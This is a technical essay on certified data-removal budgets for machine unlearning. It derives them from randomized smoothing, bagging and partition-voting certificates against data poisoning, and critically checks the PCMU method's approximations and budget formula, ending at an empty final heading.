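# Certified data-removal budgets from randomized smoothing, for centralised and federated models

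## What a removal budget promises, and the smoothing theorem behind it

Machine unlearning means making a trained model equal, or close, to one trained without some specified data. Most methods wait for a deletion request and then repair the model. With a certified removal budget, the developer proves before any request arrives that the model would have come out the same with up to a certain number of training points or users missing, and that number is the budget. Some of these proofs rest on randomized smoothing, which replaces a function by its most probable output under random noise on its input. Researchers invented the technique to protect image classifiers against tampered pictures, so using it for deletions requires adapting a theorem about test inputs to training sets.

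### From a deletion request to a budget

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, headed *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, lets people obtain the erasure of their personal data "without undue delay". The grounds listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* include withdrawn consent, an objection to direct marketing and unlawful processing. Removing a row's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the row from a database, because training on it changed many weights at once and nobody can identify how much of each weight came from that row.

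The obvious remedy is to discard the model, take out the data and train again. Every other method is judged against this, because the removed data has no influence on the retrained model. But retraining is slow. *Prompt Certified Machine Unlearning with Randomized Gradient Smoothing and Quantization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports times for a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The original training took 687 seconds, and retraining took 629 seconds after removing 10% of the data and 561 seconds after removing 20%. So each deletion takes nearly as long as the original training.

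Ten minutes of retraining is a small burden, but Shrishak (2025) points out in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, that the burden becomes serious for larger models, especially when many requests are likely. Retraining also requires that the developer still has the training data. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) treats this need to store the full dataset as retraining's main drawback.

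One well-known shortcut, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), divides the data among several models and retrains only those that used the deleted points. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, note that the affected model is offline during retraining and that splitting the data can hurt accuracy. They suggest instead training once and certifying, for each query, that retraining without any set of up to n points would give the same prediction. If every query is certified, the system could stay online while the number of deletion requests remains below n.

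A budget of this kind limits the total number of points removed across all requests. If the budget is 100 points, requests to remove 60 and then 30 leave room for 10 more, because the certificate has to cover all the removed points together. Once the requests exceed the budget, the developer has to retrain, or at least certify again.

### What "the same as retraining" means

The training set D splits into D_f, the part to forget, and D_r, the part to remember. Training from scratch on D_r gives the retrained model. Training usually involves random initial weights and a random order of examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. A fair comparison is therefore between two probability distributions over models.

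In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) call unlearning exact when the updated model has the same distribution as the retrained one, for every training set and every choice of D_f. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to a stated tolerance, under a stated measure of distance. A popular choice is the (ε, δ) guarantee, which limits how much the probability of any outcome may differ between the two.

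Under the exact definition, doing nothing can count as unlearning, because the standard is the model that retraining would have produced, and that may be the model already running. A removal budget relies on this fact.

Much work on language models uses the word "unlearning" more loosely. Yoon and colleagues object to applying it to a model that merely refuses certain questions, since the data's influence may remain in the weights. A correct answer to a "forgotten" question doesn't prove that unlearning failed either, because a model retrained without the data may still answer correctly from what it learned elsewhere.

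A model's removal budget generally can't be worked out from the finished model alone. Suppose a rule learns a cut-off by storing the largest of 1,000 distinct numbers. Deleting any of the other 999 changes nothing, but deleting the largest lowers the cut-off to the second largest, which the rule doesn't store. Two datasets with the same maximum but different second-largest numbers therefore give the same rule before that deletion and different rules after it. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that for simple threshold learners, the information needed to handle arbitrary deletions can be as large as the entire dataset. A certificate therefore has to use the training data and the training procedure as well as the weights.

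That limits where budgets can apply. According to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), exact methods typically require a particular training procedure, which rules out foundation models (large general-purpose models) already trained in the ordinary way. Smoothing certificates have much the same problem when the noise must be added during training.

In a removal certificate, "robustness" means that the model or its answers do not change when training data are removed. It does not cover changes to test inputs, so a classifier with a removal budget of 1,000 training points could still misclassify an image after someone changes three pixels.

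A removal budget means little without the model's accuracy, because a bad model can also have a large budget. A program that labels every picture "cat" has an unlimited one. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) similarly notes that a model that ignores its data maximises "computational deletion capacity", the number of points that a method can remove within a given computing time. Unlike a removal budget, the older notion of deletion capacity takes accuracy into account. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) studies this notion, which counts the points that a model can unlearn without harm to its accuracy.

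### The smoothing theorem

The certificates use a theorem from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The theorem concerns a smoothed classifier g built from any classifier f, a function that assigns a class to an input x. Given x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x.

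Call the most probable class c_A. Let p_A be a lower bound on its probability and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, with p_A at least as large as p_B. Then g returns c_A for every input whose ordinary (Euclidean) distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 because half the distribution lies below zero, while Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326.

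With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.05 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 0.233. With a closer vote of 0.6 against 0.4, the same noise would give a radius of only 0.025. Increasing σ raises the radius directly, but it also tends to bring the two probabilities closer together, because f receives a noisier input.

The proof uses the worst-case classifier consistent with what is known about f, which is only that f returns c_A on at least a share p_A of the cloud of noisy points around x. Shifting the input by a vector δ of length r moves the centre of this cloud to x + δ. The worst-case classifier places the region labelled c_A so that it contains at least p_A of the original cloud's weight but as little of the shifted cloud's weight as possible.

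By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on the most powerful statistical tests, the opponent should fill the region with the points where the shifted cloud is least dense relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the shifted density to the original depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst region is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

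The boundary has to lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x to contain a share p_A of the original cloud. Once the cloud has moved by r, the boundary is r closer to its centre, so the probability of c_A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the mirror-image argument, the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Since Φ is increasing, c_A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ, which simplifies to r < R. In the worked example, the guaranteed vote is 91% against 9% after a shift of 0.1, 63% against 37% after 0.2, and tied at 0.233.

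Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from these two probabilities alone. Provided p_A + p_B is at most 1, for every shift longer than R, some classifier matches the probabilities but changes its smoothed answer under that shift. A particular classifier may be far more stable than R suggests. They construct one whose smoothed answer is the same everywhere, even though the formula certifies an arbitrarily small radius. A small certified radius is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is fragile.

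### Why the certificate comes with a confidence level

For a neural network, nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess c_A, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often c_A appears. They use a binomial confidence bound to turn the count into a value for p_A, and set p_B to 1 − p_A. If p_A does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. With the error rate set at 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate.

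Certifying large radii this way takes many samples. Even if all n samples agree, the best available lower bound on the probability is 0.001 to the power 1/n. Reaching p_A = 0.99, as in the example, takes 688 unanimous samples. Using 100,000 unanimous samples, about 145 times as many, raises the radius from 0.233 to only about 0.381.

The confidence level also applies to one certificate at a time. Someone who certifies 1,000 outputs at 99.9% confidence each should allow for about one false certificate among them. A model can have millions of weights, so a joint guarantee over all of them needs a much smaller error rate for each, and therefore more samples.

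Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of test images, and on 49% it was both right and certified at radius 0.5. To certify radius 3, Cohen and colleagues used σ = 1, and accuracy fell to 44%, with 12% certified at that radius. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

### From altered inputs to removed data

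Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, it could conceivably be transferred to deletions. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that allows non-Gaussian noise. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, explains the most important step here, which is that f can include the entire training procedure, with the training set as part of its input. Adding noise to the training set then gives certificates against changes to it. Zhang and colleagues extended this by analogy to deletion in their 2022 method, PCMU.

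| Certifying a classifier | Certifying against removal |
|---|---|
| Test input | Training set, or a summary of it |
| Attack on the input | Removal of training data |
| Class label | Trained output, such as a prediction or a rounded gradient |

The promise is only that the prediction will not change. In Rosenfeld's setting, a certified prediction that is wrong would also have been wrong without the tampering. Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction "certified stable" if no permitted change to the data alters it, and "certified correct" if it also matches the true label.

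Each sample from f now requires training a model from scratch on a noisy copy of the training set, and useful certificates need thousands of samples. Rosenfeld calls this intractable for ordinary training and instead uses a simple classifier on top of fixed features, which takes little computation to train. Other methods have to find their own object to smooth that takes less computation than ordinary training.

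The analogy also leaves out a mathematical step. The theorem bounds a distance, which must be converted into a number of points or users to give a budget. Suppose that removing any single point moves the smoothed quantity by at most s. Then k removals move it by at most ks, and the certificate covers every k for which ks is less than R. With R = 0.233 and s = 0.01, the budget is 23 points.

Without a limit on s, even a very large R gives no budget, because a single extreme point could account for the whole distance. For a budget in users, s has to cover everything one user contributed, which may be one photograph or ten thousand. Much of the strength of a removal certificate depends on this conversion from distance to budget, so I think it belongs in the main text.

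### What to ask of each certificate

Certificates that look alike can differ in what they hold fixed. Some fix only the prediction on one test input, so the weights can still change, and someone with access to them might still find traces of the deleted data. Others fix all the parameters, and therefore every prediction. A certificate for a single gradient step (one small update of the weights during training) falls between the two. If the first step is certified, the training runs with and without the deleted data have the same weights after it, but each of the thousands of steps that follow needs its own certificate, because the runs can diverge at any uncertified step. Other certificates fix a probability distribution over models, usually up to a small tolerance.

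A certificate may cover worst-case or random removal. Worst-case removal means any set of the given size, including the most damaging one. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* writes it as a maximum over all sets of up to m points. Nobody can check such a claim by brute force, because 1,000 training points contain more than 10²³ sets of ten. Random removal means the points are drawn uniformly, independently of their content and of the model.

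Worst-case and random removals can have very different effects. The cut-off rule has a worst-case budget of zero because deleting the largest number changes it, but deleting 100 of its 1,000 points at random leaves it unchanged nine times in ten. If each removal moves the smoothed quantity by 0.01 in an unrelated random direction, the movements partly cancel, and the total distance typically grows with the square root of k. It reaches 0.233 after about 540 removals, compared with 23 in the worst case.

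Real deletion requests are unlikely to be a uniform random sample. People who ask for deletion may share an age, a country or a grievance, and their data may well be unusual. This matters because, in the experiments of *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), the noise needed for the same certificate varied by about a factor of ten depending on which point was deleted. A budget for random removals therefore needs an argument that the requests are random, which the right to erasure does not provide.

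A removal budget also depends on the assumptions in its proof. Sosnin and colleagues explicitly assume that the order of the data, the initial weights and the training settings stay the same between the two runs. In their formulation, removing a point just makes its batch smaller. A developer who retrained would probably reshuffle the data and might choose a new learning rate, and the certificate does not cover that run. Other proofs need a limit on how sharply the gradient can change, or a bound on the influence of each point. Such an assumption is harmless if someone can verify it for the model in question, but if the proof needs a constant that nobody can compute for a deep network, developers cannot calculate a usable budget.

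## Voting over random subsets or random labels of the training set

If the random noise acts on whole training examples, the certificate already counts examples, so there is no distance to convert into a removal budget. The first smoothing certificates for training sets worked this way. They came from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to make the model err, for example by reporting ordinary mail as spam to a filter that learns from its users. Certified defences try to prove that a prediction would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the training data. When the permitted changes include deletions, the same proof gives a removal budget.

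### Random labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* deals with an attacker who can change only labels. In the two-class version, the method flips each training label independently with probability β, trains a classifier on the result and classifies the test point. The smoothed prediction is the class that this procedure is most likely to output.

An attacker who changes r labels beforehand shifts the distribution of noisy label sets. The paper measures the shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it comes to r(1 − 2β) log((1 − β)/β). If the winning answer has probability p, the prediction can't change as long as

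r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2β) log((1 − β)/β)).

For p = 0.99, flipping 10% of the labels at random certifies nothing, because the formula gives 0.92 and r must be a whole number. Flipping 40% certifies 19 changed labels, and flipping 45% certifies 80. But labels with that much noise carry little information, so p would probably be much lower than 0.99. The paper also describes a tighter bound that certifies about twice as many changed labels for the same p, but it requires a lot of computation in advance.

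To avoid training thousands of classifiers, the paper uses least-squares classification on features that don't depend on the labels. The classifier's output for a test point is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and it predicts 1 if the sum is at least one half. Flipping the labels at random makes this a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff inequality, which limits how likely such a sum is to be far from its average, gives a bound on p without sampling, so the certificate has no failure probability.

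The exact calculation can also establish probabilities too small to estimate by sampling. For the Dogfish dataset, which has 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, the best noise level was only β = 0.0001. By the formula above, certifying 23 flips at that level requires the losing answer to have a probability below 10⁻¹⁸⁴. The smoothed classifier was right and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test pictures, while 23 flips were enough to change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's answers.

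Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier gets right and can also certify against a stated number of changes. On MNIST 1/7, a set of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, Rosenfeld reports a certified accuracy of 75% with 4% of the labels (about 520) flipped. At that point, an undefended network did worse than guessing. Without an attack, the defended classifier got 94.5% of answers right, against 99.1% for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy had already dropped to 50% at 175 flips.

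None of these numbers is a removal budget, because the proof holds the weights in the sum fixed. Flipping a label leaves the example's features in the training set, but deleting the example removes them, which changes the weights for all the other examples.

### Random subsets

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an old technique for making classifiers more accurate by training many models on random subsamples of the data and taking a majority vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that ordinary bagging already has a certificate against inserted, modified and deleted training points. The random subsampling serves as the noise used in smoothing. The theorem holds for any way of training the individual models, including randomised training of neural networks.

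Each model trains on k examples drawn with replacement from the N training examples. As before, p_A and p_B bound the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, but the vote is now over all possible subsamples.

Suppose r points are missing from the training set. A subsample of the original data avoids all of them with probability

q = (1 − r/N)^k.

The subsamples that avoid the missing points are exactly the ones that the smaller training set can produce, and they remain equally likely relative to each other. Retraining therefore keeps their votes and discards the others. In the worst case, every discarded subsample had voted for the winner. The winner is then left with p_A − (1 − q) of the original vote, and the runner-up still has at most p_B. So the prediction is safe if

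p_A − p_B > 1 − q,

which is the same as r < N(1 − (1 − p_A + p_B)^(1/k)). Jia and colleagues state this deletion-only budget as a corollary of their general theorem, apart from tiny rounding terms.

This example is calculated from the formula, not taken from their experiments. With N = 60,000, k = 100, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the lead is 0.85, so q must stay above 0.15. The largest r that satisfies this is 1,127, or 1.9% of the data. The table gives the worst possible vote after smaller and larger removals.

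| Points removed | Subsamples that avoid them | Lowest share for the winner | Highest share for the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.6% | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 43.3% | 76.9% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 18.6% | 46.3% | 26.8% |
| 1,127 | 15.0% | 33.4% | 33.3% |

The budget covers any 1,127 points. Bagging draws every point with the same probability, so an extreme outlier uses no more of the budget than an ordinary example. This holds without a bound on how much one point can influence a model. The budget is measured in examples, but drawing subsets of users instead would give one measured in users.

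I would be wary of using the full 1,127. The theorem concerns the vote over all possible subsamples, but a real ensemble has perhaps 1,000 models. If the true vote shares after retraining were 33.4% and 33.3%, an ensemble of that size could easily choose the runner-up by chance. At 500 removals the winner has at least 77% of the vote, so this is no longer a concern.

The same lead certifies more deletions than other changes. Modifying r points removes the old subsamples that contained them, as deletion does, but it also creates an equal share of new ones, all of which might vote for the runner-up. The lead then has to exceed 2(1 − q), and the budget in the example falls from 1,127 deletions to 331 modifications. The budget for insertions is 370.

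The number of deletions allowed also depends heavily on the subsample size, k. With the same votes, k = 30 would allow 3,676 deletions and k = 500 only 227, because a larger subsample is more likely to include a deleted point. But a model trained on 30 examples is usually worse than one trained on 500, so the votes would change. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, larger subsamples gave better accuracy on untouched data, but accuracy declined faster as the number of changes grew.

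The main result is for the full MNIST set, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 models and k = 100, certified accuracy was 91.1% when an attacker could insert, modify or delete 100 examples. We can also calculate from the formulas that any prediction certified against 100 arbitrary changes at these settings has a large enough lead to survive 219 deletions, so certified accuracy at 219 deletions is also at least 91.1%.

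Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with three earlier defences on MNIST 1/7, using k = 50 and 1,000 models. At 50 changed examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and the others had zero. I wouldn't read too much into the zeros for the two smoothing methods, which count altered pixels and labels. Jia and colleagues divided that count by 785, the number of pixels and labels in one example, to convert it to examples. Methods designed for scattered changes do badly on such a test. The third defence, based on differential privacy (training that limits the influence of each example), handles whole examples, so its zero is better evidence for bagging.

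The developer estimates the probabilities by sampling, as in the original smoothing method. The developer trains the 1,000 models once, uses them for all 10,000 test images, and divides the allowed error among the images so that all the certificates hold together with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 1,000 models agreed on an image, the confidence bounds would allow for some disagreement, which would limit the budget to about 1,950 deletions with k = 100.

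Without assumptions about how the individual models learn, nobody can prove a larger number of removals from the same two probabilities. Jia and colleagues show this for their general certificate, under mild conditions. The worst case is rather artificial, because every model trained on a subsample containing a removed point must have voted for the winning label, however little that point mattered. Actual predictions probably survive many more removals, but proving it requires information about how the models learn.

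### Fixed partitions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) removes the random sampling. Levine and Feizi assign each training example to one of m partitions by a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values. They train one model on each partition and predict the class with the most votes. Because the hash depends only on the example itself, deleting one example leaves the others in their partitions and affects at most one model. That model might switch its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. A lead of 101 votes therefore survives 50 deletions, and no prediction can have a budget above m/2.

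This certificate has no failure probability, but it needs training to be completely repeatable. Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed of each partition. They also had to correct a small flaw in the training code they borrowed. The code rescaled every image with constants computed from the entire dataset, so one deletion could have changed all the models at once.

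With 1,200 partitions of MNIST, each model trained on about 50 images and was right 77% of the time, but the vote was right on 95.85% of test images. Half of the test images were classified correctly with a certificate against at least 448 insertions or deletions. Using 3,000 partitions raised this median to 509 but lowered accuracy to 93.36%. More partitions don't help once each model has too little data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions lowered the median from nine to five and accuracy from 70.16% to 55.65%.

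The same paper reports a far better result for CIFAR-10, a median of 392 with 89.02% accuracy, but it holds only against flipped labels. Every model there learns from all the images, and only the labels are partitioned. Deleting an image would therefore affect every model, so the relevant number for removal is nine.

Levine and Feizi note that their median certificates are larger than bagging's on both datasets. I'm not sure the ranking would hold for deletions alone. Bagging then needs a smaller lead in votes, but partitioning needs the same lead as before, because a partition that loses a point still votes after retraining and may vote differently.

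Several later methods try to certify larger budgets from the same vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models in a structured way. It is uncertain how much more such methods can improve the budget. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, if the conjecture is true. That factor could still be large enough to raise a budget from nine to ninety.

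In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that a single change can turn any model's vote. They calculate how many label flips it would take to switch each model's vote to each other class, then find the smallest combination of flips that would overturn the majority. On CIFAR-10, ten partitions certified up to 26.5% more label flips in the median than the standard method did with 1,000 partitions. The main results use idealised, infinitely wide networks, and the certificate covers only label flips.

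The second step of their method should also work for deletions, given a proven minimum number of deletions for each model. Sosnin and colleagues could in principle supply that number, since they bound the weights a single model could reach if some points were missing. They also suggest combining their approach with voting. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the equivalent bounds for poisoning very loose, and uninformative after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. So I don't expect this combination to give a much larger deletion budget soon.

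*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives a more general framework that combines subsampling with noise on features and labels, and it reproduces several earlier certificates exactly. It doesn't cover deletions either, because it assumes an attacker who can alter existing examples but not insert or delete any.

### What the vote does not cover

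Each of these certificates covers a single prediction. If a system has answered 10,000 queries and none of the answers may change, its removal budget is the smallest of the 10,000 individual budgets, so one close vote can reduce it to zero.

Counting every prediction with too small a budget as lost is pessimistic, because the deletions that would overturn one prediction may not change another. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore computes the largest number of predictions that could change at once. It also replaces random subsampling with a hash-based scheme that controls how many models any one example can influence.

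A language model makes a separate prediction for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply partition voting to these predictions, and their guarantees cover deleted training examples as well as altered ones. However, each token's certificate assumes that the earlier tokens are unchanged, so one close vote early in the reply leaves all later tokens without a guarantee. In experiments on training from human preferences, they certified stretches of eight tokens, which is shorter than most sentences.

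Voting adds work both in training and in answering queries. In the MNIST experiment, 1,000 models with 100 examples each process 100,000 examples per pass, compared with 60,000 for one ordinary model. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues normally used subsamples of 500, so training takes ten times the work of a single model. Partitioning uses each example once, but starting so many training runs takes time. At about 20 seconds each, the 1,200 MNIST models need 6.6 hours on one graphics processor, though they can run in parallel. The extra work continues after training because every model has to process every query. Ghitu and Wicker found that the added computation was modest for training but substantial for generating text.

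The stored models that trained on the deleted example still contain its influence, so an unchanged answer does not mean the example has been erased. The certificate protects only the winning label. If the service also publishes the share of models that voted for that label, someone without access to the weights might notice a difference after retraining. In the example with 500 removals, that share could fall from 90% to 77%.

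The developer can remove a deleted example's influence by retraining the models that used it, as in SISA. With partitions, each deletion requires retraining one model. With bagging, it requires retraining 1.7 models on average if there are 1,000 models, each trained on a subsample of 100 out of 60,000 examples. The replacement models should use fresh subsamples of the remaining data.

Bagging allows erasure without retraining. The developer can delete every model whose subsample contained a removed point. The other models are exactly the kind that bagging would have produced from the remaining data, provided that the removal requests didn't depend on which subsamples the developer had drawn. But the ensemble shrinks quickly, and after 1,127 removals only about 150 of the 1,000 models would be left.

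## Smoothing the average training example: the first PCMU certificate

PCMU (Prompt Certified Machine Unlearning), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs only one model, whereas voting over subsets needs hundreds. The developer trains it once, without knowing which points people will later ask to delete, and computes a budget B. As long as the total number of removed points stays within B, no deletion request requires updating the model, because retraining on the remaining data should produce the same gradients at every step and therefore the same weights. Identical weights would be a stronger guarantee than a voting certificate, which covers one prediction at a time.

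The first version of PCMU adds noise to the average training example. Zhang and colleagues abandon it as impractical, and their experiments use a later version that adds noise to the average gradient. The first version still matters because the later version's budget formula comes from it.

### One average example in place of the training set

The smoothing theorem needs an input that can take noise, and a whole training set is an awkward one. Xiao (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, describes a training set of 60,000 images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each, which comes to about 47 million numbers. Zhang and colleagues replace the N examples x₁, ..., x_N and their labels y₁, ..., y_N with two averages:

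x̄ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ and ȳ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

For Fashion-MNIST, x̄ is a blur of all ten kinds of clothing. The paper numbers the classes from 1, so with ten classes of equal size, ȳ is 5.5, which is not a class. Removing some examples shifts both averages a little, and this shift replaces the tampering in the original theorem.

The method then computes the gradient of the loss at (x̄, ȳ), which has T coordinates, one for each weight in the network. The smoothing theorem applies only to functions with a small set of possible outputs, so the method rounds each coordinate to −1, 0 or 1. Values below −σ²/2 become −1, values above σ²/2 become 1, and values in between become 0. With σ = 0.1, the cut-offs are −0.005 and 0.005. Finally, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both averages and takes the most probable rounded value for each coordinate.

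The paper's Theorem 3 applies the smoothing theorem to one of these coordinates. The certified radius R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) limits how far x̄ can move, and p_A and p_B refer to the two most likely of the values −1, 0 and 1. The budget formula has only one p_A and one p_B, but every coordinate needs a certificate at every training step, so a careful developer would have to use the pair from the closest vote in the whole training run.

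### The Taylor approximation

To estimate p_A and p_B by sampling, the developer would need the gradient at many noisy copies of the average example. Zhang and colleagues say 99.9% confidence would take 100,000 copies, which they consider far too slow. They instead use a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a point from its value and derivatives at that point. The developer computes the derivatives once, at (x̄, ȳ), and extrapolates to the noisy copies.

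The expansion applies to three scores between 0 and 1 that measure how close a gradient coordinate is to −σ², 0 and σ². Theorem 2 bounds the error of the extrapolation. The method then subtracts this bound from the winner's score and adds it to the runner-up's, so that an error can only make the certified radius smaller. This is a sensible precaution, but the bound itself is

Σ L_{j+1} (σM)^{j+1} / (j+1)!, summed over j = 0, 1, 2, ...

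where M is the number of sampled points and L_j limits the size of the j-th derivatives. With σ = 0.1 and M = 100,000, σM is 10,000. The first term is then 10,000 times L₁ and the second is 50 million times L₂. Since the scores never exceed 1, the bound is useless unless the derivatives are extraordinarily small. It is also odd that the error at one noisy point should grow with the number of other points in the sample. And the scores contain absolute values, which have kinks where the derivatives don't exist, so a Taylor expansion can fail on the far side of a kink.

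The scores are also poor substitutes for probabilities. With σ = 0.1, the highest score a coordinate can get is about 0.337, and the runner-up then gets 0.333. If p_A and p_B were averages of these scores, as some of the paper's notation suggests, the budget formula would require more than 300 million examples to remain in the training set. The certificate makes sense only if p_A is the share of noisy copies on which a value wins.

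The approximation may not be necessary. The 100,000 samples come from Cohen and colleagues, who give that number for a radius of 4σ. The radius of 0.233 in the earlier example is 2.3σ and needed only 688 samples. Each noisy copy also provides all T gradient coordinates at once. A joint guarantee for a million coordinates, with the allowed error divided equally among them, would raise the number only to 2,062. That is still a lot of computation for every training step, but it is about a fiftieth of what Zhang and colleagues feared.

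### From the radius to a budget

Theorem 4 turns R into a number of points. The proof first assumes that the examples follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x̄, with standard deviation σ in each of the d input dimensions, the same σ as in the noise the method adds.

Suppose B points leave. The other N − B points have an average x̄_r, and the average of N − B independent draws has variance

σ²/(N − B)

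in each dimension. Its standard deviation is therefore σ/√(N − B) per dimension, and the vector made of d such numbers has length σ√d/√(N − B).

The proof then uses the three-sigma rule, which is that a normal variable lies within three standard deviations of its mean 99.73% of the time. It treats 99.73% as close enough to certainty and requires

R ≥ 3σ√d / √(N − B).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives N − B ≥ 9dσ²/R², or

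B ≤ N − 9dσ²/R².

The last step is to insert the formula for R. Its square contains σ²/4, so σ cancels and the 9 becomes 36:

B ≤ N − 36d / (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))².

For Fashion-MNIST, N is 60,000 and d is 784, so 36d is 28,224. The probabilities in these examples are illustrative.

| p_A | p_B | Difference of the Φ⁻¹ values | Points that must remain | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.653 | 1,304 | 58,696 |
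| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.366 | 15,126 | 44,874 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.524 | 102,635 | none |

With a nearly unanimous vote, the developer could delete 97.8% of the training set and keep the same model. Even with a vote of 70% against 20%, the developer could delete three quarters of the data. In the earlier bagging example, which also had 60,000 training points, a vote of 90% against 5% certified only 1,127 deletions.

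The number of points that must remain doesn't depend on N. With a million images of the same size and the 0.99 vote, the developer could delete 998,696 and keep 1,304. Opinion polls work on the same principle, since a random sample of 1,304 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one, but the comparison holds only if the sample is random.

### The Gaussian assumption

The proof makes the Gaussian assumption "without loss of generality", but the general case doesn't follow from the Gaussian one. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so they can't be exactly Gaussian, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be bright or dark together.

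The more important problem is that the proof uses the same σ for the noise and the spread of the data, although the developer chooses only the noise. If pixels have a standard deviation of τ, the proof should require 9dτ²/R² points to remain, and σ no longer cancels. With σ = 0.1, the vote of 0.99 against 0.01, and τ = 0.3, the number that must remain is nine times as large and the budget falls from 58,696 to 48,265. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel can have a standard deviation above 0.5, and at τ = 0.5 the budget is 27,405. The developer can measure τ from the training data, so this mistake is easy to repair for random removals.

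Once τ is correct, the formula is actually too strict for random removals. The proof uses the variance of x̄_r by itself, although the quantity that matters is the gap between x̄_r and x̄. The two averages share N − B points, so they tend to move together. If the removed points have average x̄_f, the gap is

x̄_r − x̄ = (B/N) (x̄_r − x̄_f).

For independent examples, x̄_r and x̄_f have variances σ²/(N − B) and σ²/B. The variance of the gap in each dimension is therefore

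(B/N)² (σ²/(N − B) + σ²/B) = σ²B / (N(N − B)).

This is B/N times the variance in the proof. When 10% of the data leaves, the proof overstates the variance tenfold.

If the paper's formula requires K points to remain, the same three-sigma condition with the correct variance gives B ≤ N²/(N + K). The budgets in the table would become 58,723, 47,919 and 22,135 if we still assume τ = σ. The vote of 50% against 30%, which had no budget before, would allow the developer to remove more than a third of the data.

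The three-sigma margin is also wider than necessary in high dimensions. Under the Gaussian assumption, the distance between two averages of 784-pixel images is almost always within a few per cent of its typical value. The proof allows for three times that distance, which would be exceeded far less than 0.27% of the time.

The analysis of random removals doesn't require Gaussian data either. Apart from a negligible correction, the variance formula also holds for uniform draws from any fixed dataset, with σ² replaced by the measured variance. Without any assumption about the data's distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the gap stays within the three-sigma limit in at least eight cases out of nine. For averages of thousands of ordinary images, the actual success rate should be much higher.

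### When the removals are not random

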